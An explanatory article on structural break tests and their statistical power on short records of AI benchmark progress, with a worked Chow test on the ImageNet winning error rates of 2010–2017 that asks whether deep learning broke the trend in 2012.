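# Structural break tests and their power on short records of AI progress

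## What a structural break is, and what records of AI progress look like

Did the arrival of deep learning around 2012 change the rate at which AI systems improve on benchmarks? Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Its best-known early success came in the 2012 round of ImageNet, an annual competition in labelling photographs, where one such network made far fewer mistakes than any rival. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, the competition had then been running for only two years, which leaves the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". That makes it hard to say that the trend broke in 2012.

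In econometrics, the branch of statistics that deals with economic data, a structural break is a date at which the coefficients of a regression change. For a trend line over time, the coefficients are the line's height and slope. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, note that economists have worried about such changes since at least the 1930s, and that statisticians call these breaks "change-points". Economists typically use structural break tests to ask whether the link between inflation and unemployment weakened at some point, or whether the US Federal Reserve set interest rates differently under different chairmen.

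Economists consider their series short. El-Shagi and Giesen (2010), in *Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time*, refer to small samples because a typical quarterly US series rarely exceeds 200 observations. A series of AI results often has ten to twenty.

### Benchmarks and record series

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes it as one or more datasets and a metric for scoring performance on them. For ImageNet, the dataset is a large collection of photographs, and a common metric is the share that a system labels wrongly. Benchmarks are older than deep learning. According to the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, they appeared in the late 1950s and became popular in the late 1980s.

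A state-of-the-art result is the best score anyone has reported on a benchmark up to that time. A record series is the dated list of results that each beat every earlier result. Suppose six teams report, in order, scores of 60, 58, 63, 61, 62 and 70. The record series is 60, 63, 70. Half of the results drop out because they set no record, which is the first reason such series are short. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied 25 popular benchmarks with around 2,000 results between them, or about 80 each before removing those that set no record.

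Most benchmarks never become popular. Ott and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, and only 51% of these had results at three or more different dates. To sort the curves of best results by shape, they required at least five entries spread over at least a year, and 654 benchmarks qualified, about one in six. Their worked example, a benchmark for answering questions about pictures, has five records between October 2015 and April 2017. A series of fifteen records is therefore fairly long.

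Researchers also move on to a harder benchmark once scores come near the ceiling. Until then, results are unevenly spaced because they arrive when a team finishes a paper or a yearly competition closes. Ott and colleagues found three broad shapes among the curves: steady growth, early growth followed by a standstill, and a standstill followed by a burst. They write that a standstill may occur because the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest, or the benchmark has reached its ceiling. Bursts must be ambiguous too, so finding a break in a record series does not establish its cause. A rush of researchers to a neglected benchmark can steepen its record without any new method.

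Records of AI progress can also be missing results that were published. Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a public website that collected scores from research papers. To check how complete it was, they picked 20 datasets and drew a random sample of 365 papers that cited them. Fourteen reported a new best result. Scaled up to all the papers citing those datasets, this implies about 291 papers with new best results, of which the website had 95, or roughly a third. Because the estimate rests on fourteen papers, sampling error alone would allow a share anywhere from about a fifth to about three fifths, but even the highest share would leave many records missing.

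Gaps of this kind can make steady progress look like a break. If the true records are 60 in 2014, 65 in 2015 and 70 in 2016, and the 2015 record is missing, the chart shows a single jump of ten points. A break in 2012 is also hard to test for because the number of benchmarks in the data began to rise only in 2013, so many series have no data from before the break. Meta, which ran the data's source, Papers With Code, shut the site down in July 2025 (Codesota, *Papers with Code, retired*, 2026). A member of the open-source team at the AI company Hugging Face revived it under the same name in May 2026, and it had about 3,000 evaluations in the first week, according to *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026).

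### The trend line and the ways it can break

The simplest description of steady progress is a straight line:

y = a + bt + error

Here y is the score, t is the date, a is the line's height at the starting date, and b is the slope, the gain per year. The error is the difference between an actual result and the line. The score can be the raw percentage, but many analysts prefer the logarithm of the error rate, because they consider going from 50% wrong to 49% easier than going from 2% to 1%. The choice matters because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. AI Impacts put the 2012 jump in ImageNet results at three, four or six years' worth of earlier progress, depending on the scale.

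A break at date T adds two terms to the equation:

y = a + bt + dD + cD(t − T) + error

D is zero before T and one from T onwards. The coefficient d is a level shift, a one-time jump that leaves the slope unchanged. The coefficient c is a slope change, a lasting change in the rate of progress. A slope change without a jump is also called a kink. The scores below are for a benchmark that starts at 50 points and gains 2 points a year before a break in year 5, without any error.

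| Year | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 50 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 68 |
| Level shift of 6 points | 50 | 58 | 66 | 68 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| Slope change from 2 to 4 points a year | 50 | 58 | 60 | 64 | 68 | 72 | 76 |
| Both | 50 | 58 | 66 | 70 | 74 | 78 | 82 |

The difference between the middle two rows matters a lot for claims about AI. After a level shift, progress continues at the old pace from a higher starting point. After a slope change, it continues at a new pace, and the gap to the old trend widens every year. But both rows are at 72 in year 8, so telling them apart takes several results after the break that lie close to the trend line.

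A residual is the vertical distance between a data point and the fitted line, positive above the line and negative below it. The usual way of fitting a line, least squares, chooses a and b to minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Dividing that sum by the number of points minus the number of fitted coefficients, and then taking the square root, gives the residual standard deviation, σ, which measures the typical distance of the points from the line.

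In the row where the slope doubles, with all ten years from 0 to 9 filled in, the best single straight line rises by 2.85 points a year and has a sum of squared residuals of 20.6. Two separate lines, one for years 0 to 4 and one for years 5 to 9, fit every point exactly, so their sum is zero. But the single line is never off by more than 2.5 points, so a doubling of the rate of progress would be hard to see if ordinary results on this benchmark scattered by two or three points around their trend. The results are almost the same for the row with the level shift, where the best single line rises by 2.91 points a year and the sum of squared residuals is 21.8.

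Many tests for a structural break measure how much the sum of squared residuals falls when the line is allowed to break. The sum almost always falls, even if there was no break, because two lines have more coefficients than one and can always fit at least as well. The tests therefore use standard statistical hypothesis testing to judge whether the fall is larger than chance would produce.

### Size, power and p-values

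The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, which here is that one line, with the same a and b throughout, describes the whole series. The test statistic is a number computed from the data that tends to be large when the line has broken. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.03 means that series without a break would produce such a large statistic 3% of the time, not that there is a 3% chance that no break occurred.

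A test's size is the probability that it reports a break when there is none. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, which makes the nominal, or intended, size 5%, but the actual size can differ. Power is the probability that a test reports a break when there is one. It always refers to a break of a stated kind and magnitude, because large breaks are easier to detect than small ones.

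A test's false alarm rate and its power can both be measured by simulation. El-Shagi and Giesen generated 100,000 artificial series of 100 observations with no break and counted how often various tests raised a false alarm. One widely used test raised false alarms at only about two thirds of its nominal rate. They then simulated series with a break in the middle, 10,000 for each of 100 break strengths, and counted how often the tests detected it. Even the best tests detected fewer than 40% of the breaks that were just strong enough to be significant if the date were known. Each series had 100 well-behaved observations, several times as many as most AI records contain.

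When a test has low power, its failure to reject is weak evidence that nothing changed. Hansen (1992) gives an example from a dispute about the American economy. Some economists held that shocks to national output had lasted longer during the Depression and the Second World War than before or after. Estimates of this persistence differed considerably between periods from 1889 to 1987, but a stability test did not reject the null hypothesis that it was constant. Hansen then simulated series in which the persistence really changed, and the test rejected in only 30% of them, so its failure to reject on the actual data does little to settle the dispute.

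**Failing to reject the null hypothesis is strong evidence against a break only when the test had high power.** Suppose a researcher thinks a break of a certain magnitude is as likely as not, and runs a test with a size of 5%. If the test has 90% power and does not reject, the probability of a break drops from 50% to about 10%. If it has 20% power, the probability drops only to 46%, yet the researcher could report "we found no significant break" in both cases. Low power also weakens positive results. With the same starting odds, a rejection raises the probability of a break to about 95% when power is 90%, but only to 80% when power is 20%.

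### Three tests and where they come from

The choice of test depends on what one knows about the breaks. When the date is fixed before looking at the data, the Chow test compares the fit of a single line with that of separate lines before and after the date. When the date is unknown, the sup-Wald test computes a similar statistic at every allowed date and takes the largest. When there may be several breaks, the Bai–Perron method finds the dates that minimize the total sum of squared residuals and tests how many breaks the data support.

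The first of these goes back to Chow (1960), *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*. The economist Gregory Chow had fitted a regression and wanted to know whether additional observations belonged to the same regression. Students at the time found the paper hard, according to the encyclopedia entry *Chow Test*, and the method spread only after Franklin Fisher showed in 1970 that it was a case of the F-test, the standard way to check several coefficients at once.

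The usual p-value for a break at a chosen date is not valid if the date was picked by looking at the data. Hansen's example is the oil shock of 1974. Everyone "knows" it slowed economic growth, but they know this because growth slowed afterwards, so anyone who picks 1974 for that reason has used the data to choose the date. The same objection applies to choosing 2012 because ImageNet error rates fell that year. Boldea and Hall add that a significant result at the chosen date may reflect a change at a different one.

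Quandt (1960) had already proposed searching for the date at which the evidence for a switch is strongest. The largest of many statistics is naturally larger than a single one, so the ordinary tables of critical values do not apply. Quandt found this in sampling experiments and used them to draw up a provisional table. Hansen writes that few people used the test for the next thirty years because there was no theory of how the largest statistic behaves. Standard theory does not cover the case because the null hypothesis is that there is no break, so the date of the break has no meaning under it. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, gave a general theory and tables of critical values.

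Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the theory to several breaks, covering how to estimate their dates and test how many there are. Much of this work is asymptotic, meaning it describes how the tests and estimates behave as the number of observations grows without limit. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, explain that this requires each stretch between breaks to lengthen in proportion to the series. A benchmark that reaches its ceiling after fifteen records cannot produce a series that keeps growing, so the size and power of a test on such short data have to come from exact small-sample formulas or from simulation.

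## The Chow test, worked on the ImageNet results of 2010–2017

The Chow test has an exact small-sample formula, so an analyst can run it on as few as eight data points. The ImageNet competition provides eight winning error rates, one for each year from 2010 to 2017. A test for a break between 2011 and 2012 is not significant on any of three common scales, although it comes very close on one.

### How the test works

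Let n be the number of data points and k the number of coefficients in one line. A trend line has a height and a slope, so k is 2. Write SSR for the sum of squared residuals. The test then takes four steps:

1. Fit one line to all n points. Its sum is SSR_one.
2. Fit one line to the points before the break date and another to the points after it. Their sums add up to SSR_two.
3. Compute F = [(SSR_one − SSR_two)/k] / [SSR_two/(n − 2k)].
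4. Look up the p-value of F.

The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient. The denominator estimates σ², the residual variance, from the scatter around the two lines. A break increases the numerator and so raises F. Without a break, the extra coefficients fit only noise, so the numerator also estimates σ² and F tends to be near 1.

For a trend line, the p-value is (SSR_two/SSR_one) raised to the power (n − 4)/2. With eight points the power is 2, so the p-value is the square of the ratio. To get a p-value below 0.05, the ratio must be below 0.224, so splitting the line must reduce the sum of squared residuals by at least 78%. The equivalent threshold for F is 6.94.

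*Dummy Variables and Predictive Tests for Structural Change* (Dufour, 1980) assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance before and after the break. The analyst must also have chosen the break date without looking at the data. If all these assumptions hold, the p-value is exact however short the series is. Independence is doubtful for any series of records, because each record has to beat the last.

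### When one side is too short to fit

An analyst cannot fit a separate line to a side with fewer than k points. Chow therefore also gave a predictive version of the test. It fits a line to the long side only and asks whether that line predicts the points on the short side. If the long side has n₁ points and the short side n₂, the statistic is

F = [(SSR_one − SSR_long)/n₂] / [SSR_long/(n₁ − k)]

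With a single point on the short side, this amounts to checking whether the point falls inside the line's prediction interval. Dufour showed that giving each short-side point its own extra coefficient yields the same F. The coefficients also reveal which points are out of line. He applied this to an equation that economists used to predict US national income, with quarterly data from 1953 to 1976 and a break at the start of 1970. Both versions of the Chow test were significant, but only 2 of the 28 quarters after the break were clearly off, and without those two, neither test was significant. Since two odd quarters out of 96 were enough to produce a "break", one odd year out of eight can certainly produce one too.

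ImageNet has two results before 2012. A line through two points leaves no residual, so the two versions of the test give the same answer when the short side is 2010–2011. The predictive version does not work in the other direction, where the trend is fitted to 2010–2011 and used to predict later results. With two points, n₁ − k is zero and there is no scatter from which to estimate σ, so nobody could have tested the 2012 result against the earlier trend when it came out, however large the jump.

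### The winning error rates

In the competition's main task, a system labels photographs using 1,000 possible categories. The usual measure is top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label is not among the system's five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists every team's result from 2010 to 2014. The later figures are in ImageNet's 2015, 2016 and 2017 results. The figures for all eight years agree with the rounded chart in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, by the organisers Park, Liu and colleagues (2017). The series ends in 2017 because the organisers retired the task. By then, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the best systems made fewer than half as many mistakes as a trained human.

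| Year | Winner | Top-5 error (%) | Fall from the year before | Fitted by one log line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2 | – | 33.7 |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8 | 9% | 22.6 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 | 36% | 15.1 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 | 29% | 10.1 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 | 43% | 6.8 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 | 47% | 4.6 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99 | 16% | 3.1 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 | 25% | 2.0 |

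Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 competition with AlexNet, a deep network. The figures for 2010 to 2014 are for systems that used only the competition's training data. With extra data, AlexNet reached 15.3% and Clarifai 11.2%, but using those figures barely changes the main result below.

One problem is that the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, the year of the supposed break. Russakovsky and colleagues nonetheless consider the years comparable because the size of the dataset stayed the same. The other teams' results give them some support. XRCE's error rate rose from 25.8%, the winning result in 2011, to 27.1% in 2012, whereas much easier categories should have lowered it. The 2012 runner-up, ISI, improved a lot, from 36.0% to 26.2%, but that was still worse than the 2011 winning result,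 so 2012 would not have set a record without AlexNet.

### The test on a log scale

On a log scale, a straight line means that the error rate falls by the same percentage every year. The best single line through the natural logarithms falls by 0.40 a year, or 33%. Its SSR is 0.145, and its R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is 0.98. With a break between 2011 and 2012, the first line fits its two points perfectly and the second has an SSR of 0.090. So:

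F = [(0.145 − 0.090)/2] / [0.090/4] ≈ 1.2

The p-value is 0.38, so the log scale offers almost no evidence that the trend broke.

The last column of the table helps to explain this surprising result. The single line fitted to all eight years puts the 2012 error at 15.1%, slightly better than AlexNet's result. The error rate fell by 36% in 2012, much more than in 2011, but it fell by even more in both 2014 and 2015. The result furthest from the line is ResNet's in 2015. If the test allows only a level shift, with the same slope before and after, the estimated jump in 2012 is a 7% *increase* in the error rate, which is far from significant.

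A change in slope remains possible. The error rate fell by 9% a year before the break and by 34% a year after it, but the first rate comes from only two results. If those two had the same scatter as the later ones, the 95% confidence interval for the rate before 2012 runs from a fall of 49% a year to a rise of 65%, and the later rate is well inside that interval.

The predictive version of the test gives the same result. Extended backwards, the line for 2012–2017 implies an error of 24.2% in 2011 and 36.9% in 2010. The 2011 winner's actual error was close to this, at 25.8%. The 2010 winner's error, at 28.2%, was much lower than the later trend implies, but Dufour's statistic for that single point is only −1.2, and it would have to be beyond ±2.8 to be significant. So the little evidence for a break comes mostly from the unexpectedly low error in the first competition.

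### The same test on two other scales

With raw error rates, the single line has an SSR of 62.6 and the two lines have a combined SSR of 17.6. That gives F ≈ 5.1 and p ≈ 0.08, much closer to significance. A third option is to use 1/error, the number of photographs a system labels per mistake, which rose from 3.5 in 2010 to 44 in 2017. On that scale, F ≈ 6.8 and p ≈ 0.052, just above the 0.05 threshold.

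| Scale | R² of one line | Squared residuals removed by the break | F | p | AI Impacts' measure of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log error | 0.98 | 38% | 1.2 | 0.38 | 4 years |
| Raw error | 0.92 | 72% | 5.1 | 0.08 | 3 years |
| 1/error | 0.90 | 77% | 6.8 | 0.05 | 6 years |

Every row uses the same data and differs only in what "steady progress" means. On the raw scale, it means that the error rate falls by the same number of percentage points every year, which cannot go on for long when the rate is already low. A single line fitted to the raw error rates predicts an error of −1.9% for 2017. Two lines can follow a bend better than one, so the bend raises the Chow test statistic even if nothing happened in 2012.

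An invented series makes the point. Suppose the error rate falls by exactly 33% every year for eight years, with no break and no noise. The Chow test on the raw rates, with the break after the second year, gives F ≈ 22 and p ≈ 0.007. **A perfectly steady series "breaks" more convincingly on the raw scale than the real ImageNet results do.**

A narrower test, which uses raw error rates and looks only for a level shift, finds a significant shift in the real data (p ≈ 0.016) of about 8 percentage points in the expected direction. But it also finds a significant shift in the invented series (p ≈ 0.04). A researcher who tried several scales and several kinds of break could find a combination that gave a significant result and report a break in 2012, even with every calculation correct.

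The reciprocal scale has the opposite problem. Its single line predicts an impossible value for 2010, about −3 photographs per mistake. Of the three scales, only the log scale has a single line that gives possible values for all eight years, which is a reason to prefer it.

However, choosing the scale on which a single line fits best also favours finding no break. It is better to choose on grounds independent of the data. AI Impacts expects the last percentage points of error to be the hardest to remove, which rules out the raw scale but leaves the other two. The evidence for a break then ranges from negligible to borderline, depending on which of the two is used, and eight data points are too few to choose between them.

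### AI Impacts' measure of the jump

AI Impacts calculated how many years of earlier progress AlexNet's improvement equaled, but did not run a significance test. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, also by AI Impacts, describes the calculation, which divides the new jump by the previous yearly rate and then subtracts the years that actually passed. On the raw scale, the error rate fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011 and by 9.4 points in 2012. That is 3.9 years of progress in one year, so AlexNet was about 3 years ahead. The same steps give 4 years on the log scale and 6 on the reciprocal scale.

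These figures depend on one yearly change. If the 2011 winner had scored 26.8% instead of 25.8%, the raw figure would be 6.4 years, and if it had scored 24.8%, the figure would be only 1.5 years. The organisers had replaced about a third of the categories that year, so the score could plausibly have differed by one percentage point. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points to measure a jump, and ImageNet had exactly two.

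AI Impacts counts a jump as substantial only if it is worth at least ten years of earlier progress, so AlexNet does not qualify on any of the scales. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), updated in 2020, found ten events in the history of technology that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress. This measure compares AlexNet only with what came before, whereas the Chow test also uses the five later years, which make a fall of 36% look ordinary.

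### Why a striking jump can fail the test

AlexNet clearly beat its rivals. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test photographs at random and recomputed each team's error rate, to see how much it depended on the choice of photographs. The 99.9% interval was 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up. With so many photographs, even small differences between systems are statistically significant.

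The Chow test tests whether the yearly winners follow one trend, not whether one system was better than another in 2012. Its sample is therefore the eight winners, however many photographs each of them labelled. The relevant noise is how far a typical winner lies from the trend. On the log scale that is about 15% of the error rate, far more than the uncertainty from the photographs.

The test result depends more on the missing years before 2010 than on the size of the jump. If the competition had started in 2006 and the error rate had fallen by the same 9% a year until 2011, the four extra points would lie exactly on the earlier line, and the log-scale test would give F ≈ 44, about ten times the threshold of 4.46 for twelve points. Realistic scatter in the extra points would lower F, but it could fall a long way and still exceed the threshold. The verdict would change from no evidence of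 a break to strong evidence, even though the later results were the same. The ImageNet results cannot show whether image recognition really was progressing that slowly before 2010, though older benchmarks might.

The estimated slope on the log scale increased almost fivefold, yet the change was not significant, which suggests that the test had little power. The result is therefore not good evidence that deep learning made no difference to the trend.

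### Was 2012 chosen in advance?

All the p-values above assume a break date fixed in advance, but people test 2012 because AlexNet won so clearly that year. In *Searching for a Break in GNP*, Christiano (1988) studied the same problem in claims that the trend of American output had broken after the war. Once he accounted for how the date was chosen, the evidence did not justify giving up the assumption of an unbroken trend.

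For ImageNet, the correction can only weaken the case for a break, because it raises the threshold that F must pass. The log-scale result was already not significant. The reciprocal result (p = 0.052) would move further from significance, and the level shift on raw error rates might no longer be significant.

One could defend 2012 on grounds other than the error rates. Russakovsky and colleagues call that year a "turning point" because large neural networks entered the competition. The vast majority of entries used them in 2013, and almost all teams did in 2014. This is good evidence of a change in methods, but it does not make the date independent of the scores, since the other teams switched because AlexNet had won. The win also attracted more entries. Park and colleagues count 29 in 2012, 81 in 2013 and 123 in 2014. The best of 123 entries will tend to beat the best of 29 even if the methods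 are equally good, so a faster fall in error rates after 2012 could partly reflect the larger number of entries.

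## How large a break ten to twenty points can reveal

On a record of ten to twenty results, a break has to be large for a test to be likely to find it. With twelve evenly spaced results, a test finds a slope change 80% of the time only if the change per interval is at least slightly larger than σ, the typical scatter of the results around their trend. A level shift has to be nearly four times σ. Both figures assume that the analyst knows the break date in advance, that the errors are independent and normally distributed, and that half of the results come after the break. Real AI records rarely meet these conditions, and the break usually has to be even larger when they don't.

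### Signal and noise

Suppose the analyst also knows which kind of break to look for, and so adds a single term to the trend line: D for a level shift or D(t − T) for a slope change. Least squares then estimates the size of the break with a standard error of σ/√S. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. S measures how much of the break term a straight line cannot imitate, and one can calculate it before seeing any results:

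1. Write down the break term at each date. For a level shift in the middle of twelve points, this gives six zeros and six ones. For a slope change, it gives six zeros followed by 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 5.5, because the kink lies halfway between the sixth and seventh points.
2. Fit a straight line over time to these twelve numbers.
3. Add up the squared residuals.

The sum is 8.75 for the slope change and 0.73 for the level shift. For any even number of points n, with the break in the middle, the sum is n(n² − 4)/192 for the slope change and n(n² − 4)/[16(n² − 1)] for the level shift. If the dates are irregular, the same three steps work with the actual dates.

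The strength of the signal is the true break divided by its standard error:

δ = (break size/σ) · √S

The test divides the estimated break by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a critical value, which is 2.26 for twelve points and three coefficients. A break with δ = 2.26 is therefore significant only about half the time, since the estimate is about as likely to fall below the true value as above it. For 80% power, the true break must be about 0.88 standard errors larger. Schochet (2021), in *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences*, gives the general rule that the minimum detectable effect is the sum of these two numbers multiplied by the standard error. Here the sum is about 3.15, so the minimum detectable slope change is 3.15/√8.75, or 1.07σ per interval.

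| Results | S, slope change | S, level shift | δ needed | Minimum detectable slope change, per interval | Its distance from the old trend at the last result | Minimum detectable level shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.61 | 3.28 | 1.5σ | 6.6σ | 4.2σ |
| 12 | 8.75 | 0.73 | 3.15 | 1.1σ | 5.9σ | 3.7σ |
| 14 | 14.0 | 0.86 | 3.08 | 0.82σ | 5.4σ | 3.3σ |
| 20 | 41.25 | 1.24 | 2.97 | 0.46σ | 4.4σ | 2.7σ |

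The effect of a 1.1σ change in slope accumulates, so by the twelfth result the new line is almost 6σ away from where the old trend would have been.

Going from ten results to twenty cuts the smallest detectable slope change by a factor of about three, but the smallest detectable level shift by a factor of only 1.6. Much of the gain for slopes comes from the longer period that twenty results cover at the same spacing. Ten yearly results can reveal a slope change of 1.5σ per year. Twenty half-yearly results cover about the same period and can reveal a change of 0.46σ per interval, or 0.93σ per year. Because the period covered matters so much, a benchmark that produces twelve records in a single year provides little evidence about a change in the yearly rate of progress, unless its results lie very close to their trend.

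### Why a trend hides a level shift

A straight line fits a step well. If a series jumps up in the middle, the best single line slopes upwards and passes close to both halves. With twelve points, this line accounts for 76% of the variation that the step creates, and the largest gap between the line and the step is only 44% of the jump. So even with a jump of 3.7σ, the smallest that a test can reliably find, the underlying values are at most 1.6σ from the line, which is hard to see among residuals that are typically 1σ.

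The same problem arises when companies evaluate rewards for their best customers. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, consider an airline that ranks its customers by loyalty and upgrades the top half. Loyal customers would have spent more anyway, so the analyst has to separate the effect of the upgrade from that of loyalty. The estimated effect has four times the variance it would have if the airline had assigned upgrades at random, so N customers ranked this way are only as informative as N/4 customers in a randomised experiment. In a record series, time takes the place of loyalty. Results after the break would have been better even without it, and nobody can assign dates at random.

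Schochet's formula for a single series with a common slope before and after the break gives the same figure. With twelve points, estimating the trend multiplies the variance of the level-shift estimate by 4.1. A record series always has a trend, but if it had none and the analyst knew it, the minimum detectable level shift would fall from 3.7σ to around 1.8σ.

### Doubling the rate of progress

For AI, the natural unit for the scatter σ is a year of progress at the old rate. If σ equals one year's progress, a typical result is about as good as the trend would predict for a year earlier or later. The table gives the probability of detecting a slope that doubles halfway through a series of yearly results.

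| Yearly results | σ = half a year's progress | σ = one year's progress | σ = two years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 48% | 16% |
| 12 | over 99% | 75% | 26% |
| 20 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

With twelve results, a test can be almost certain to detect the same doubling or likely to miss it, depending on the scatter, so no minimum number of points can guarantee adequate power. Researchers who use interrupted time series analysis, which evaluates policies by comparing trend lines before and after a change, have nonetheless proposed minimums. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* (van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens, 2024) lists recommendations of six, eight and twelve points. It also cites two reviews of published studies, with median series lengths of 48 and 39 points. Beard, Brown and Shahab (2025) object in *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction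 research* that such rules ignore both the noise in the data and the size of the effect.

By this measure the ImageNet winners were not especially noisy, and the shortage of results before 2012 was a bigger obstacle to detecting a break. On the log scale, σ was about 0.15 and the error rate fell by about 0.40 a year, so σ was less than half a year's progress. With twelve such results, six of them before 2012, a test would have had 80% power to detect a speed-up as small as 40%.

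All these figures are for a test of a slope change alone. The Chow test lets both the height and the slope of the line change, so its threshold is set for two coefficients, and it has one fewer degree of freedom for estimating σ. With twelve results and σ equal to one year's progress, its power to detect a doubling is about 58% instead of 75%. If σ is two years' progress, its power is about 18% instead of 26%. The minimum detectable slope change rises from 1.1σ to 1.3σ, and the minimum detectable level shift from 3.7σ to 4.4σ.

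The extra coefficient protects against testing for the wrong kind of break. When the break is in the middle of an evenly spaced series, a level shift and a slope change leave uncorrelated patterns of residuals around the best single line. A test for a slope change alone will therefore almost never detect a pure level shift, however large, except as a false alarm. The loss of power is usually worth accepting unless the analyst has a good reason, independent of the data, to expect one kind of break. Searching for an unknown date reduces power further, because the threshold has to rise again.

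### Breaks near the end of a record

People usually start talking about an acceleration when only a few results have come in since it supposedly began. The next table keeps the series at twelve points and moves the break towards the end. The calculation is symmetrical, so the figures also apply to a break equally close to the start.

| Results after the break | Minimum detectable slope change, per interval | Minimum detectable level shift |
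|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1σ | 3.7σ |
| 4 | 1.3σ | 3.4σ |
| 3 | 1.7σ | 3.2σ |
| 2 | 2.7σ | 3.2σ |
| 1 | 7.5σ | 3.8σ |

A slope change moves results away from the old trend gradually, so it is much harder to detect when few results follow it. A level shift at first becomes slightly easier to detect as the break moves from the middle of the series toward the end, because a step near the end looks less like a straight line. With only one result after the break, the two are impossible to tell apart. For example, a slope change of 7.5σ per interval that begins half an interval before the last result moves that result by about 3.8σ, the same as a level shift of that size.

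A longer history before the break helps less than one might expect. With three results after the break and seventeen before it, instead of nine, the minimum detectable slope change falls only from 1.7σ to 1.3σ. Even if the analyst knew the old trend and σ perfectly, it would still be about 0.95σ. **Three new results cannot reliably reveal a moderate acceleration, however long the earlier record is.**

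ImageNet has the opposite imbalance, with two results before the supposed break and six after it. Schochet recommends at least three points on each side of a break, and preferably four, to model the trends. For a test that looks only for a slope change, the minimum detectable change is about 3.5σ a year with the ImageNet dates, compared with 2.2σ if the break had been in the middle of the eight years.

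The data seem to show that the yearly fall in the error rate increased from 9% to 34% between the 2011 and 2012 competitions. If that change was real and came without a jump, and σ was 0.15 on the log scale, the Chow test would have been significant about one time in four. Its p-value of 0.38 could therefore easily have occurred even if deep learning had made progress almost five times as fast on that scale.

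### Checking the figures against simulations

*A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025) simulated interrupted time series of 10 to 100 points, with 10,000 series for each combination of settings. For 20 points with the break in the middle, 80% power required a level shift of 3σ or a slope change of 0.5σ per interval. The formula gives 2.7σ and 0.46σ. Linden's figures should be somewhat higher than the formula's, because neighbouring errors in the simulations had a correlation of 0.5 and break sizes were tested in steps rather than continuously.

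Linden's test needed a larger slope change to detect a break one third or two thirds of the way through the series than one in the middle. The break's position made no clear difference to the size of the level shift needed.

Linden calls the results for ten points unreliable. The smallest detectable effects were up to four times as large as for 20 points, though much of that increase is expected, since the formula gives a factor of three for slope changes. But stronger correlation between the errors generally made breaks easier to detect at ten points and harder at every other length, which suggests that the correction for correlated errors does not work properly on such short series. Linden therefore warns that a significant result from fewer than 20 points could be a false alarm.

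Beard and colleagues set a minimum of 20 points for their simulations because the correlation between errors was hard to estimate in shorter series. With 40 points, no trend to estimate and a correlation of 0.5, a level shift had to be 1.8 times the standard deviation of the random noise to give 80% power, about twice what the formula gives for independent errors.

Even that figure may be too high. In the same simulations, the test had 17% power to detect a shift of only 0.1, which a test with a true size of 5% would detect barely more than 5% of the time. Most of those detections must have been false alarms, and a test with too many false alarms seems more powerful than it is.

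In simulations of school test scores, van Leeuwen and colleagues could detect much smaller changes with eight to twelve time points. They looked for changes equal to 30% of the earlier slope. Detecting a slope change took 500 pupils at each of eight time points, and detecting a level shift took 1,100 pupils at each of twelve. More pupils helped because differences between pupils were the main source of noise. Adding photographs to ImageNet would not help in the same way, because the scatter that matters there is between yearly winners.

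### Significant breaks look larger than they are

When power is low, the estimates that reach significance also tend to be too large. For the same twelve yearly results, if σ equals two years' progress and the slope truly doubles, the change is one extra year's progress per year, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.68. The estimate normally has to exceed 2.26 × 0.68, or about 1.5, to be significant. An accurate estimate would therefore fail the test, and most of those that pass do so because chance has inflated them.

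Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that the exaggeration, relative to the true effect, decreases as power increases. Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, measured it by simulating clinical trials that compared two treatments, with about 500,000 significant results at each level of power. On average, the significant estimates were 1.13 times the true effect at 80% power, 1.41 times at 50%, and 2.12 times at 20%.

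For the twelve-point series, the same calculation gives an exaggeration of about 13% when σ is one year's progress and about 75% when it is two. In the noisier case, if the rate of progress truly doubled, the significant results would on average show an increase to 2.75 times the old rate. The exaggeration is a little smaller than in Jaksic and colleagues' trials at the same power because twelve points give only a rough estimate of σ, and when the scatter happens to look small, even a modest estimated change in the rate can be significant.

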